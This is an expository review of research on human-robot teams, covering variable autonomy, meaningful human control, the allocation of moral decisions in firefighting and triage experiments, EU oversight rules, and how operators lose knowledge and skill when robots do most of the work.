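In a mixed-initiative system, either the operator or the robot can take or hand over control without being asked. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) tested this with robots for disaster sites. The robot could drive itself to a point that the operator clicked on a map, or she could steer it with a joypad. In one version, only the operator could switch between these modes. In the other, a program could also switch when it measured poor progress.

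In a simulated arena, the robot navigated better with the version in which both could switch, and operators reported less workload and did better at a second task, mentally rotating three-dimensional shapes. On a real robot in a realistic setting, however, the operator and the program took control from each other. The program could not detect when the operator had a new goal. If she turned away from the old destination to look at something, the program could register her driving as poor progress and take over just when she had a good reason to steer.

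The program lacked a fact that only she had, so measuring her driving better would not have fixed this. She could have entered the new goal, but that takes time, and she might not realise that the program needed it. Chiou and colleagues had also found in earlier work that operators switch modes because the situation calls for it, because performance is getting worse, or simply because they prefer one mode. A program that measures only performance will misinterpret switches made for the other two reasons.

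In Schermerhorn and Scheutz's *Dynamic Robot Autonomy* (2009), people accepted a robot that could make its own decisions for the good of a human-robot team. They saw it more as a team member and found it easier to work with. The difference from the disaster robot may be that here the robot and the person shared a goal that both knew.

Baber, Waterson and colleagues (2024) propose assigning jobs using scores that change during a mission in *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function*. Each team member rates the others on whether they can do a job, how reliably they do it, and whether they keep to the team's goals and rules. The most capable member may then lose a job to the next best if the others do not trust it enough. The researchers explored the idea in a simulated maze with four software agents, so it is still unknown whether people could keep such scores up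 to date in an emergency.

### Letting the operator choose the mode

A simpler way to avoid a fight is to decide beforehand whose command wins. On the construction robot that Chen and colleagues tested in 2026, the operator chooses remote control, shared control or full autonomy for each skill, such as drilling or fastening a screw. If commands conflict, the robot follows a fixed order:

| Priority | Source of the command | Effect |
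|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emergency stop | Stops all movement |
| 2 | Limits on force and working area | Can overrule the operator |
| 3 | Operator, while she holds a grip button | Replaces the robot's own command |
| 4 | The robot's controller | Runs when nothing above it applies |

The operator's command replaces the robot's instead of being combined with it, so the two do not conflict. The robot can also return control to the operator or stop if its sensor readings are too uncertain.

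The operator still has to choose well. In a separate test in an undisturbed scene, Chen and colleagues gave her one more part of the drilling job at a time:

| What the operator does | Success | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96% | 15 s |
| Selects the target | 92% | 18 s |
| Also approaches it | 88% | 22 s |
| Also aligns the drill | 72% | 32 s |
| Also drills | 58% | 59 s |
| Also pulls the drill back | 53% | 93 s |

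Performance dropped only slightly when novices selected and approached the target, but much more when they had to align the drill and control the drilling. An operator who steps in because the robot has lost sight of the target should therefore help it find the target, then let it do the rest.

Knowing when to step in is harder. With objects falling through the scene, the robot succeeded in 93 of 100 attempts alone and 82 in the divided mode. With other moving objects in the workspace, it succeeded in 42 alone and 74 in the divided mode. An operator who had just watched the robot cope with falling objects might reasonably expect it to cope with the other moving objects too.

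Chen and colleagues fixed the division in each trial, so they did not measure how well operators choose. By their figures, an operator who always picked the better mode would succeed in 82% of attempts on average across the undisturbed scene and the eight disturbed ones, compared with 78% for the divided mode and 66% for the robot alone. She would also save time compared with always using the divided mode, since a successful hole took about 39 seconds in that mode and about 15 when the robot worked alone. If she made one mistake and left the robot alone among the other moving objects, her average would fall to 78%.

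## Reserving some decisions for people on grounds of responsibility

A robot that asks for help only when it is unsure will keep every decision it is sure about. Some writers would still give certain decisions to a person, even if the robot would decide as well or better. Suppose a firefighting robot finds a badly injured victim in a burning office, and someone has to decide whether to send in a firefighter. The robot may measure the heat more accurately than anyone outside. But if the firefighter dies, the family, the fire service and perhaps a court will want someone to answer for the decision, and a robot cannot do that.

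Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when no person can fairly answer for what an automated system did. Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022), in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, distinguish four kinds:

- **Culpability:** nobody deserves the blame for the harm.
- **Moral accountability:** the people involved cannot understand the system's behaviour or explain it to others.
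- **Public accountability:** officials cannot explain the behaviour of a system they are responsible for.
- **Active responsibility:** people are not able or willing to do their part in preventing harm.

Keeping a person near the controls does not close these gaps. According to *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, operators of automated weapons often have too little information and time, and people tend to accept whatever the system proposes. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2023), in *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control*, cite findings that drivers take 2 to 26 seconds to regain control from an automated car. The law may hold a driver responsible for a crash that happened before she could have taken control.

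*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* explains that such problems led writers on autonomous weapons to demand "meaningful" human control. The term caught on before anyone had defined it precisely enough for engineers to use.

### Tracking: a machine that responds to human reasons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, propose two necessary conditions for such control, tracking and tracing. They start from a theory by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza about when people are responsible for their actions. In this theory, the process that leads to an action has to respond to reasons and be the person's own. The process may fail to respond to reasons when, for example, someone with a severe fear of open spaces sees good reason to help an injured person in the street but is unable to go outside. Santoni de Sio and van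 den Hoven extend the theory by treating a machine as part of the process through which people act.

**Tracking** requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation. It must be a system that would have behaved differently if a morally relevant fact, or what people had reason to do, had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure with an image-recognition program that learned to tell wolves from huskies. The program gave good results only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a rescue robot that recognised people by their high-visibility jackets might do well on a building site but miss a visitor in a dark coat.

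Tracking also requires that the operator can learn the morally relevant facts in time, and that her beliefs change when those facts do. If the robot's camera has frozen on an image of an empty corridor, she will believe the corridor is empty whether or not someone is lying there.

The relevant reasons can be society's rather than the operator's. A self-driving car should obey the traffic rules even if its driver would like to speed, because the rules express the reasons of the society that made them. A system that tracks human reasons can still behave badly. If a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot spare civilians, the weapon may be responding to the commander's bad reasons. The attack is then unlawful but under human control, and the commander is to blame.

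Designers can also satisfy the condition by changing the robot's surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for automated vehicles that cannot deal safely with cyclists. Separate lanes remove a condition on the overtaking list that the vehicle cannot check.

### Tracing: a person who understands the machine

**Tracing** requires that the system's behaviour lead back to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must be able to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have, and must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

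Tracing requires at least one person to have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that only the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept this responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training. Neither group has both kinds of understanding, so there is still a gap in responsibility.

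Responsibility can depend on what a person did earlier, as it does for a drunk driver who chose to drink before driving. A pilot who relies on an automatic collision-avoidance system may have no time to judge its instructions in an emergency. But she can check beforehand, or have others check, that the aircraft will let her do what she ought to. The designers have a duty to make this check reasonably easy.

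They can fail in that duty. Calvert and colleagues discuss the two Boeing Max crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Sensors connected to a new automatic control system were faulty, and the pilots did not know the system was on board. They could not have checked it, so tracing responsibility leads to the people who designed and introduced the system rather than to the pilots.

To show how much a responsible person may have to know, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a list of questions for generals by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor. The right-hand column adapts it to the firefighting robot:

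| What a general must consider | What the robot's operator must consider |
|---|---|
| The weapon's range, accuracy and power, and whether civilians are near | How far the hose reaches, and whether the jet could injure a victim |
| Whether it can comply with the laws of war on this battlefield | Whether it can follow the fire service's rules in this building |
| Whether the mission may need closer human supervision | Whether the fire may spread in a way that the robot cannot handle |
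| Whether staff can switch it off at once | Whether she can stop it at once, even on a weak radio link |
| Whether the enemy could tamper with its software | Whether anyone could interfere with its commands |
| How well its operators are trained | Whether she has trained with this robot |

She can answer most of these questions before the robot enters the building. In the debate over autonomous weapons, some legal scholars hold that a person must approve each attack shortly before it happens, while others think careful planning beforehand can be enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control need not be direct, but they doubt that commanders currently understand the weapons well enough. They think a person can remain responsible for decisions she leaves to a robot, provided she understood what she was leaving to it.

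*Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2024) reports an argument that tracing alone should determine who is responsible. If a staircase is about to collapse, the operator, the designer and a passer-by all have the same reason to keep people off it, so a robot's response to the danger doesn't show which of them is responsible. On this view, tracking still matters for judging whether the robot behaves well.

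Tracing is also harder to observe. Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, found in driving-simulator experiments that behavioural data could capture some aspects of tracking, but that behaviour alone was not enough to infer tracing. A driver who keeps her hands on the wheel may or may not think she is responsible for what the car does, so researchers have to ask her.

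### Four ways to divide moral decisions

To turn these conditions into a division of work, a designer can treat moral decisions as sub-tasks. Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2020), in *Allocation of Moral Decision-Making in Human-Agent Teams*, separate making a moral decision from noticing that one is needed. They describe four patterns:

| Pattern | What the person does | What the machine does | Main weakness |
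|---|---|---|---|
| Human moral decision maker | Watches the work, notices moral questions and decides them | Does the ordinary work | She may be overloaded or bored and miss a question, so the machine settles it by default |
| Supported | Notices moral questions and decides them | Does the ordinary work and explains the situation when she steps in | The explanation may bias her |
| Coactive | Does something else until called, then decides with the machine | Does the ordinary work, notices moral questions, calls her and briefs her | She cannot step in uncalled, and the briefing may take too long |
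| Autonomous | States her values beforehand | Does everything else, including moral decisions | Her values may be hard to capture and may change |

In 2020, van der Waa and colleagues considered the autonomous pattern impossible to implement effectively. They also warned that if designers misuse the first pattern, the person may become an "ethical scapegoat", blamed for decisions she had no real chance to notice.

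In their example of the supported pattern, a doctor interrupts a surgical robot to correct a complication that threatens the patient. The robot's records show that the patient had set limits on how much quality of life they would accept losing, and that correcting the complication could exceed those limits. The robot reminds the doctor of this and explains the likely effect of each option before the doctor decides.

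The coactive pattern requires less of the person but relies on the robot to recognise when a moral question arises. If the robot misses one, it does not call for help, just as it does not when a condition is missing from a state table. This is a particular problem because people often disagree about which situations raise a moral question.

Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, tested three patterns with ambulance nurses in a simulated pandemic. Each nurse worked with a software agent to send patients to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home, with too few places for everyone. The nurses felt in control when the consequences appeared quickly, but less in control and less responsible when the consequences came much later. They made little use of the agent's explanations during the task, though they called them useful afterwards. This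 may be because of the time pressure, which would also be present in a real emergency.

The same study suggests measuring control by whether people feel in control, whether the team keeps to official guidelines, and whether its behaviour fits the person's own values. Van den Bosch and colleagues (2025) later tested similar measures in another pandemic triage experiment.

### The firefighting experiment

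Verhagen and colleagues developed a fifth arrangement with the Rotterdam fire service's robots in mind. The robot makes the ordinary decisions and passes morally sensitive ones to the operator, who can also take back any decision the robot keeps. They asked five experts how to measure the operator's control. If the robot wrongly treats a sensitive decision as ordinary, it counts as a "hit" when the operator takes the decision back and a "miss" when she doesn't. The experts thought misses mattered much more than needless interventions. They also agreed that if she misses a decision because she is overloaded, the robot is not under meaningful control, even though she has the authority to intervene.

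Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, then tested the arrangement in a simulation. To give the robot a measure of moral sensitivity, they asked firefighters which facts mattered and had 54 people rate various situations. From the ratings they derived a formula for each of four kinds of decision. The formula for sending in a firefighter to rescue someone is

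*M* = 6.47 − 0.050 *R* − 1.91 *T* − 0.48 *D*.

*M* is the moral sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 6, and *R* is the number of minutes until the building may collapse. *T* is 1 if the temperature is below a safety limit and 0 if it is above. *D* is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire and 0 if not. With 40 minutes left, a temperature above the limit and a victim far from the source, *M* is 6.47 − 2.00 = 4.47. If the temperature is below the limit, *M* falls to 2.56.

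The raters became uncomfortable with a machine deciding once sensitivity exceeded about 4.2. Verhagen and colleagues therefore built one robot that handed decisions to the operator when sensitivity was above 3.5, and a more autonomous one that did so only above 5.0. In the hotter building, the first robot would leave the rescue decision to the operator, while the second would make it itself.

The 72 participants came from the researchers' university and personal contacts, and most were between 25 and 34. Each worked with both robots, searching for victims in a simulated building with 14 offices. Participants also received one of three kinds of explanation. One gave only basic information, another added how much each fact contributed to the sensitivity score, and the third added the possible good and bad consequences of each option.

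The team scored meaningful control on five measures: how much control participants felt they had, what they knew about the situation, what they knew about the robot, how well they intervened, and how responsible they considered themselves. The overall score was the lowest of the five, so a participant who understood everything but rarely intervened when necessary would still score badly.

| | Less autonomous robot | More autonomous robot |
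|---|---|---|
| Decisions passed to the participant | 70.6% | 18.6% |
| Trust in the robot's morality (0–7) | 5.81 | 5.44 |
| Trust in its ability (0–7) | 5.92 | 5.65 |
| Meaningful control (0–100%) | 50.6% | 46.9% |

The differences in moral trust and control were statistically significant, but the difference in trust in the robot's ability was not. Participants also overruled the less autonomous robot's allocations less often.

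When the more autonomous robot kept a decision with a sensitivity of 4.2 or higher, participants took it back only 27% of the time on average. Those who saw the possible consequences took back more decisions, especially the sensitive ones. But the overall link between explanations and interventions was weak, and the explanations did not significantly change the control score.

The advantage in control is less than four percentage points, and some of it probably comes from the scoring. The less autonomous robot had already passed the sensitive decisions to participants, so they could score well on intervention by leaving its allocations alone. With the other robot, they had to notice sensitive decisions and take them back. The result shows that receiving a decision is easier than reclaiming it. It does not show that participants decided better than the robot, and most of them rescued every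 victim with either robot.

Only 53% of participants noticed a difference between the robots, although one passed nearly four times as many decisions to them as the other. This is a bad sign for tracing, because people who do not notice how much a robot decides are unlikely to understand what they are answering for. Trained firefighters might notice more. Of the participants who noticed the difference, 58% preferred the less autonomous robot and 29% the more autonomous one.

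The threshold of 4.2 reflects how comfortable people were with a machine deciding, which is a poor guide to who has the necessary knowledge. In a very hot building close to collapse, the formula assigns the decision to the operator when she has the least time to study it.

### When the machine knows better

Leaving a decision to a person may do more harm if the machine has better and more timely knowledge. Devitt (2021) raises this possibility in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, which examines what such weapons would have to know without arguing for or against them. In one of her examples, a child walks into a building when a missile is already on its way there. A person far away may learn of this too late, but a missile that detected the child could abort or change course. Another weapon might calculate faster than any human which corner of a building to hit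 to cause the least harm. Devitt considers this advantage in timely knowledge a reason to think using such weapons could be ethically justified, and she asks whether there are decisions that humans should not control.

As in the valve calculation, an operator's own mistakes can cancel the benefit of involving her, even if her only role is to overrule the robot. Suppose a rescue robot makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 decisions. If she corrects half of these but also wrongly overrules 1% of the 980 correct decisions, there will still be about 20 mistakes.

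One reply is that the machine's advantage may cover only some of the facts that matter. Devitt herself begins with a story from Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*. A girl herding goats in Afghanistan circled Scharre's team of American snipers and reported their position to the Taliban by radio. The soldiers did not shoot her, but a weapon programmed to attack combatants might legally have shot her. The weapon could have had complete information about her position and her radio without the soldiers' understanding that shooting her would be wrong.

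Devitt requires a machine's beliefs to be justified as well as true. A drone that normally confirms a target with its own cameras, outside intelligence and a human operator may have to withdraw if it loses contact and has only its cameras. It might still be right about the target, but it would no longer have good enough grounds to act.

Santoni de Sio and colleagues give a more practical reason to insist on responsibility: it helps prevent harm. If nobody clearly has to answer for a system, the people around it may not be able or motivated enough to stop things from going wrong. The robot's 2% error rate comes from past conditions. A new building material or a dirty sensor could raise it, and it needs to be someone's job to notice. This is a strong reason to make a person responsible for the robot, but a weaker reason to have her make each decision.

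The two sides are closer than they appear, because tracking and tracing do not require a person to decide every case. If a commander understands how the missile recognises civilians and has approved its rule for aborting, its turn away from the child follows the commander's reasons. The commander remains responsible for the rule, which the missile applies to information it gathers late. This works best when the missile's own decision is to hold back, because letting it choose a new target requires the commander to have foreseen far more.

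Some objections would apply even if the machine were perfectly accurate. Many critics of autonomous weapons hold that it is wrong in principle for a machine to decide whether a person lives or dies. Others question whether responsibility gaps matter much, or whether human responsibility is always necessary. Calvert and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be, but answer that road traffic does not currently work that way.

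Narrowing an operator's options to help her decide may also make her feel less responsible for the result. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on human oversight in which participants were offered one, two, four or six actions. They decided best when they had only one action to accept or reject, but they also felt less responsible than in the other conditions. They rejected the single action in 22 of 700 decisions.

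### What the rules require people to know

European law already describes some of the knowledge that a human overseer needs. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can, as far as is appropriate:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
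- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override its output;
- stop it safely.

Organisations that use such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not apply to purely military systems. Under the version adopted in 2024, Article 14 would apply from August 2026 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028.

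Under the EU Machinery Regulation, which is due to apply from 20 January 2027, autonomous mobile machinery must, where relevant, have a "supervisory function" through which a person receives information at a distance. This information must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation and movement, and alert them to present or impending dangers that require intervention. The machine must not operate unless the function is active.

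Article 14 is thus mainly about understanding the system, which is close to tracing, while the Machinery Regulation also requires the kind of current information necessary for tracking. But the supervisory function only lets the supervisor start or stop the machine, or move it to a safe position and state. The supervisor can use it to prevent a dangerous action but not to order a rescue. An operator who is supposed to make the moral decisions would need further controls.

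Military policy is less specific. The 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and does not use the term "meaningful human control". It also requires an interface that trained operators can understand, that shows the system's status, and that provides clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The British principle that van Diggelen (2024) quotes likewise refers to an "appropriate form of human involvement" for each application and context. Both wordings let the human's share of decisions vary with the weapon and the situation, so much depends on who judges what is appropriate.

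In 2018, a group of government experts in the UN talks reported that operators should know a weapon's characteristics, be assured that it suits the environment, and have enough reliable information to make conscious decisions and comply with the law (quoted in Devitt). On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules, according to The Science Diplomat's article *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). Experts have two years to draft the rules, and the governments have not decided whether they will be binding. The US had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

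## Whether the operator still knows enough when the robot does most of the work

Rules that put a person in charge of a machine assume that she will know enough when she has to act, as do other ways of dividing decisions that leave the hard cases to her. An inspection robot might drive itself through a plant for three hours, then stop at a flooded doorway and prompt its operator to decide whether to go on. She may have better judgement than the robot, but because she has not been driving, she may not remember which doorway this is or how much battery power the robot needs to get back.

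Some hope that an alarm and a good display can tell the operator what she needs to know when she needs it. Others argue that people get much of this knowledge by doing the work, so she will have less of it if the robot takes over.

### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the best-known case for the second view in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), using examples mainly from industrial process control. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate whatever they can. They leave the operator with the tasks they do not know how to automate, along with the job of monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails.

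Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator changes a plant's output with a few smooth actions, while a novice makes it swing above and below the target. After months of only watching, the experienced operator may control the plant like a novice. She then cannot easily tell whether a fault or her own clumsy corrections are causing the swings. She also takes over when something has gone wrong, so she needs more skill than usual.

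The operator's task knowledge suffers too, because people recall what they use often and learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. The first people to supervise automated plants had usually run them by hand. Bainbridge reports a concern that the plants were relying on skills that later generations of operators would not have. The same could happen with robots once some of their supervisors have never driven one.

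World knowledge takes time to build. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. They kept in mind mainly predictions and decisions they could use later, rather than readings. An operator who has to take over at once has none of these and must act on very little information.

Watching the robot does not give the operator the knowledge she needs. Bainbridge cites research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep her attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making her write down the readings does not help, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor the readings, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of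 Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) cites the 1987 crash of a Northwest Airlines jet at Detroit, in which the crew had not set the wing flaps and slats correctly for take-off and the warning system they relied on did not work.

Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 that nearly hit the Pacific after one of its engines gradually failed. The autopilot had been correcting for the loss of power, so the pilot did not know about it until the autopilot could no longer do so. Bainbridge therefore wants automatic systems to fail obviously, and to report unusual changes even while they can still correct them.

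Her last point is that when a computer makes decisions faster than a person and weighs more factors, the operator cannot check its reasoning as it works. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But if the designers installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why the operator's judgement should be the test.

### Experiments in which the automation fails

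Bainbridge's paper is mostly argument. Kaber and Endsley tested part of that argument on 30 students with a computer game in which coloured boxes moved towards the centre of a screen. Players won points for removing boxes and lost points for any that reached the centre. They could not remove every box, so they had to plan which to remove first.

The computer helped at one of ten levels, which differed in who suggested plans, who chose one and who carried it out. Each student played four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation failed three times and the student had to play by hand for a minute. In the other two, the researchers froze the game three times and asked questions about what was happening. Five of the levels show the main results:

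| Level | Suggests plans | Chooses | Carries out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual control | Human | Human | Human | Most boxes overlooked |
| Action support | Human | Human | Both | More boxes dealt with than by hand, better recovery from failures |
| Batch processing | Human | Human | Computer | More boxes dealt with than by hand, worse recovery |
| Automated decision making | Both | Computer | Computer | Few boxes overlooked, good understanding, worse recovery |
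| Supervisory control | Computer | Computer | Computer | Good understanding |

Recovery was worst at the levels where boxes went into a queue for the computer to process. Kaber and Endsley think those students were concentrating on future boxes and missed what was happening at the time, including the failure. This fits Bainbridge's argument, but the results on how well students understood the game do not. Students understood the state of the game better when the computer made the choices, probably because they had less to do. Under automated decision making, they understood the game well but recovered badly.

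Endsley and Kaber's fuller report of the experiment, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), adds that performance was worse when the human and computer suggested plans together than when either did so alone. People gained most from having the computer carry out the plan, but only while the computer was functioning.

Thirty students is a small sample for comparing ten levels. Ten minutes is also too short for a person to lose a skill, so the experiment tests only her attention and her grasp of the situation. It doesn't measure how far her skills would decline over a year of supervising.

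### The trade-off and the dispute about it

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, describe a meta-analysis that several of them published in 2014, covering 18 experiments. "DOA" stands for degree of automation, which rises when a machine does more at a given stage of a decision or takes on later stages. The "lumberjack effect" is the prediction that more automation improves routine performance but makes performance worse when the automation fails, just as taller trees fall harder.

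The meta-analysis ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by result, then calculated how well the rankings agreed. A score of 1 means that the result always rose with automation, and −1 means that it always fell:

| Result | Experiments | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after a failure | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
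| Subjective workload | 12 | −0.24 |

These scores measure how consistent the direction of change was across the experiments, not how much performance changed. The workload result was too weak to rule out chance. Six experiments compared automating only the gathering and analysis of information with also automating the choice of action. In these, the trade-off looked much sharper, with scores of +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure, though the second score rests on only two of the six experiments.

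Most participants in this research were not professionals doing their own jobs. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the same effect among expert operators using a computerised procedure system in a full nuclear control-room simulator. As the system's automation increased, the operators did not get worse at handling faults, and a measure of their situation awareness improved.

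Wickens and colleagues raise several objections to the study. The fault was a plant valve that failed to close, while the procedure system itself kept working. The awareness test covered which plant readings mattered, but not their values at the time. The study did not measure routine performance, and eight crews per condition may have been too few to reveal a difference. The operators' own ratings also suggested that more automation left them less involved.

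The objection about the valve matters most for a semi-autonomous robot. If a pipe bursts while the robot's leak detector is working, the detector helps the operator diagnose the problem, and more automation may well help her. If the detector is wrong, she has to notice this and work without it. The simulator study offers some reassurance about the burst pipe but provides little evidence about the faulty detector.

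Jamieson and Skraaning have a broader reason to distrust the laboratory results. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so designers should learn from studies of complex systems instead of predicting from simple experiments. This is a good reason not to apply the scores above directly to a reactor robot, but it does not show that the robot's operator will cope.

Awareness and performance are also less closely related than people often assume. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found that people with better situation awareness did moderately better at their tasks. An operator can know what is happening without knowing what to do, or carry out a practised response correctly without knowing much about the situation.

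### Taking over a car

Calvert and colleagues cite findings that drivers need 2 to 26 seconds to regain control of an automated car. At 100 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 56 metres in 2 seconds and 720 metres in 26. If the system asks for help when it detects an obstacle 100 metres ahead, only the quickest drivers will regain control before the car reaches it.

A quick response may still be a bad one. Suppose a driver grabs the wheel within two seconds and swerves around a stopped lorry, into a lane where she has not noticed another car. She would do well on a test of reaction time alone. A useful test also has to measure what drivers do after they take over, including whether they check the next lane and whether braking would have been safer. Kaber and Endsley measured both speed and later performance in their game, recording how soon students regained control and how many boxes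 they then dealt with.

Paying attention during the drive might help, but a designer cannot assume that a driver who has less to do will use the spare attention to watch the road. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes mixed evidence on how drivers behave when a car does part of the driving. Some studies report many more glances away from the road, while others do not. Some also find that the workload is about the same as in manual driving.

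Bainbridge recommends a reliable automatic response to failures that develop within seconds. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says they should not build the system. If a process can safely continue for several minutes, the operator has time to find out what is happening. A ground robot can often gain that time by stopping, but a drone in flight or a car on a motorway may not have a safe place to stop.

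### Supervising several robots

Companies and armies want one person to look after several robots, partly because it saves on staff and training. That divides her attention further. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, had five experienced drone operators monitor the condition of simulated aircraft. At first, the operators saw one aircraft at a time and compared its readings with a paper checklist. The researchers then put all the aircraft on one screen and added warnings for readings outside the normal range:

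| Arrangement | Aircraft | Time to check one | Time to notice a fault | Time to find its source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper checklist | 5 | 5 minutes | Usually noticed late | 13 minutes |
| Common screen with warnings | 5 | 2 minutes | About 5 seconds | No improvement |
| Common screen with warnings | 10 | 2 minutes | About 5 seconds | No improvement |

Checking all five aircraft with the paper checklist took 25 minutes, so a fault could go unseen for most of that time. The new display's warnings almost eliminated this delay and let operators handle twice as many aircraft, but operators still needed about 13 minutes to work out what was wrong. In Endsley's terms, the display greatly improved perception but did little for comprehension. It also didn't help operators notice sooner when an aircraft left its route, which still took them about three minutes.

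The same people used each design in turn, at least a month apart, so practice may explain some of the improvement. After further changes to the display, Porat and colleagues concluded that an experienced operator could supervise up to 15 drones but control only three, where control meant managing their missions and equipment such as cameras. They also cite earlier estimates of about 12 for supervision and four or five for control. The number of robots one person can manage therefore depends heavily on what that person has to know about each one.

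When there were more vehicles than one person could control well, teams generally did better than a single operator. A single operator had the advantage when the tasks were similar or the areas overlapped, because she did not have to coordinate with anyone and what she learned from one drone could help her with the next.

Switching between unrelated robots is harder. According to Porat and colleagues, it can make operators lose their orientation and situation awareness, increase their workload, and make their responses slower and less accurate. Rea and Seo point out that an operator who leaves one robot to do something else must either keep track of the robot while she is away or regain her awareness of it when she returns.

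Operators can look after fewer robots if they have to catch up on each one before helping it. If each robot needs two minutes of help every 20 minutes, one operator could in theory look after ten. If she also needs a minute each time to work out where the robot is and what it has been doing, the limit drops to six. Both figures assume that no two robots need her at once.

The review *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* describes two aids that Scott and colleagues designed for drone operators returning from an interruption. One briefly replays recent events, and the other shows them as bookmarks on a timeline. Either could show an operator some of what she missed, although what she sees depends on which events the software records.

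### Ways to keep the operator informed

The meta-analysis suggests letting the machine gather and analyse information but leaving the choice to the person. Having to choose gives the person a reason to understand the information. The review of cognitive effects mentions an experiment in which participants either worked out a route or received one from the computer. Those who received the route got better results but had less situation awareness. However, the students in Endsley and Kaber's game understood more when the computer chose.

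Another weakness of automating only the information is that it protects the operator less well from a bad search than from bad advice. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) reports an air traffic control experiment with software that highlighted aircraft that might come too close to each other, and a separate decision aid. The results suggest that reliable highlighting can help people when the decision aid fails. If both fail, people are worse off, apparently because they had let the highlighting direct their attention. Similarly, at the leaking pipe, an operator who chooses between three places marked by the robot may never look at a fourth.

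The operator could instead approve each action before the robot takes it. Porat and colleagues cite a simulation by Ruff and colleagues in which this worked better than either full manual control or letting the vehicles act unless the operator objected. But approval takes attention, and Bainbridge describes an experiment in which a computer aid made results worse. The operators still made the decisions themselves, so checking the computer only added to their work.

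Regular practice addresses the loss of skill more directly. Bainbridge suggests that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift or, if that is impractical, train on a simulator. She warns against creating artificial faults to keep operators alert, because they would then stop trusting the system. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she wants training to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She concludes that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, since their operators get the least practice at work. For a robot fleet, this would mean scheduling time for operators to drive robots that do not need help, and the usual comparison between one operator and ten leaves out that time.

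Explanations are a popular alternative because they take less working time. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of research on showing people what a machine is doing and why, calls the problem that explanations must solve the "automation conundrum". The more reliable automation becomes, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and intervene effectively. An explanation helps only if the operator reads it, and she has little reason to read it when the robot is reliable.

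Recent experiments provide at most modest evidence that explanations help. Explanations did not significantly improve control in Verhagen and colleagues' firefighting simulation, and the ambulance nurses in the triage experiment made little use of them when busy.

Bainbridge wanted computers to make decisions by methods and at a speed that a person could follow, even if other methods were more efficient. A robot controlled by a neural network has no list of rules for a person to follow. Yuan and colleagues' 2026 robot offers a partial substitute by describing the predicted result of each movement in words. A person could reject "the cup tips over" without understanding how the network planned the movement. However, the improvement they reported was not in what operators understood. If a prediction is poor, the robot could also give a clear and convincing description of something that will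 not happen.

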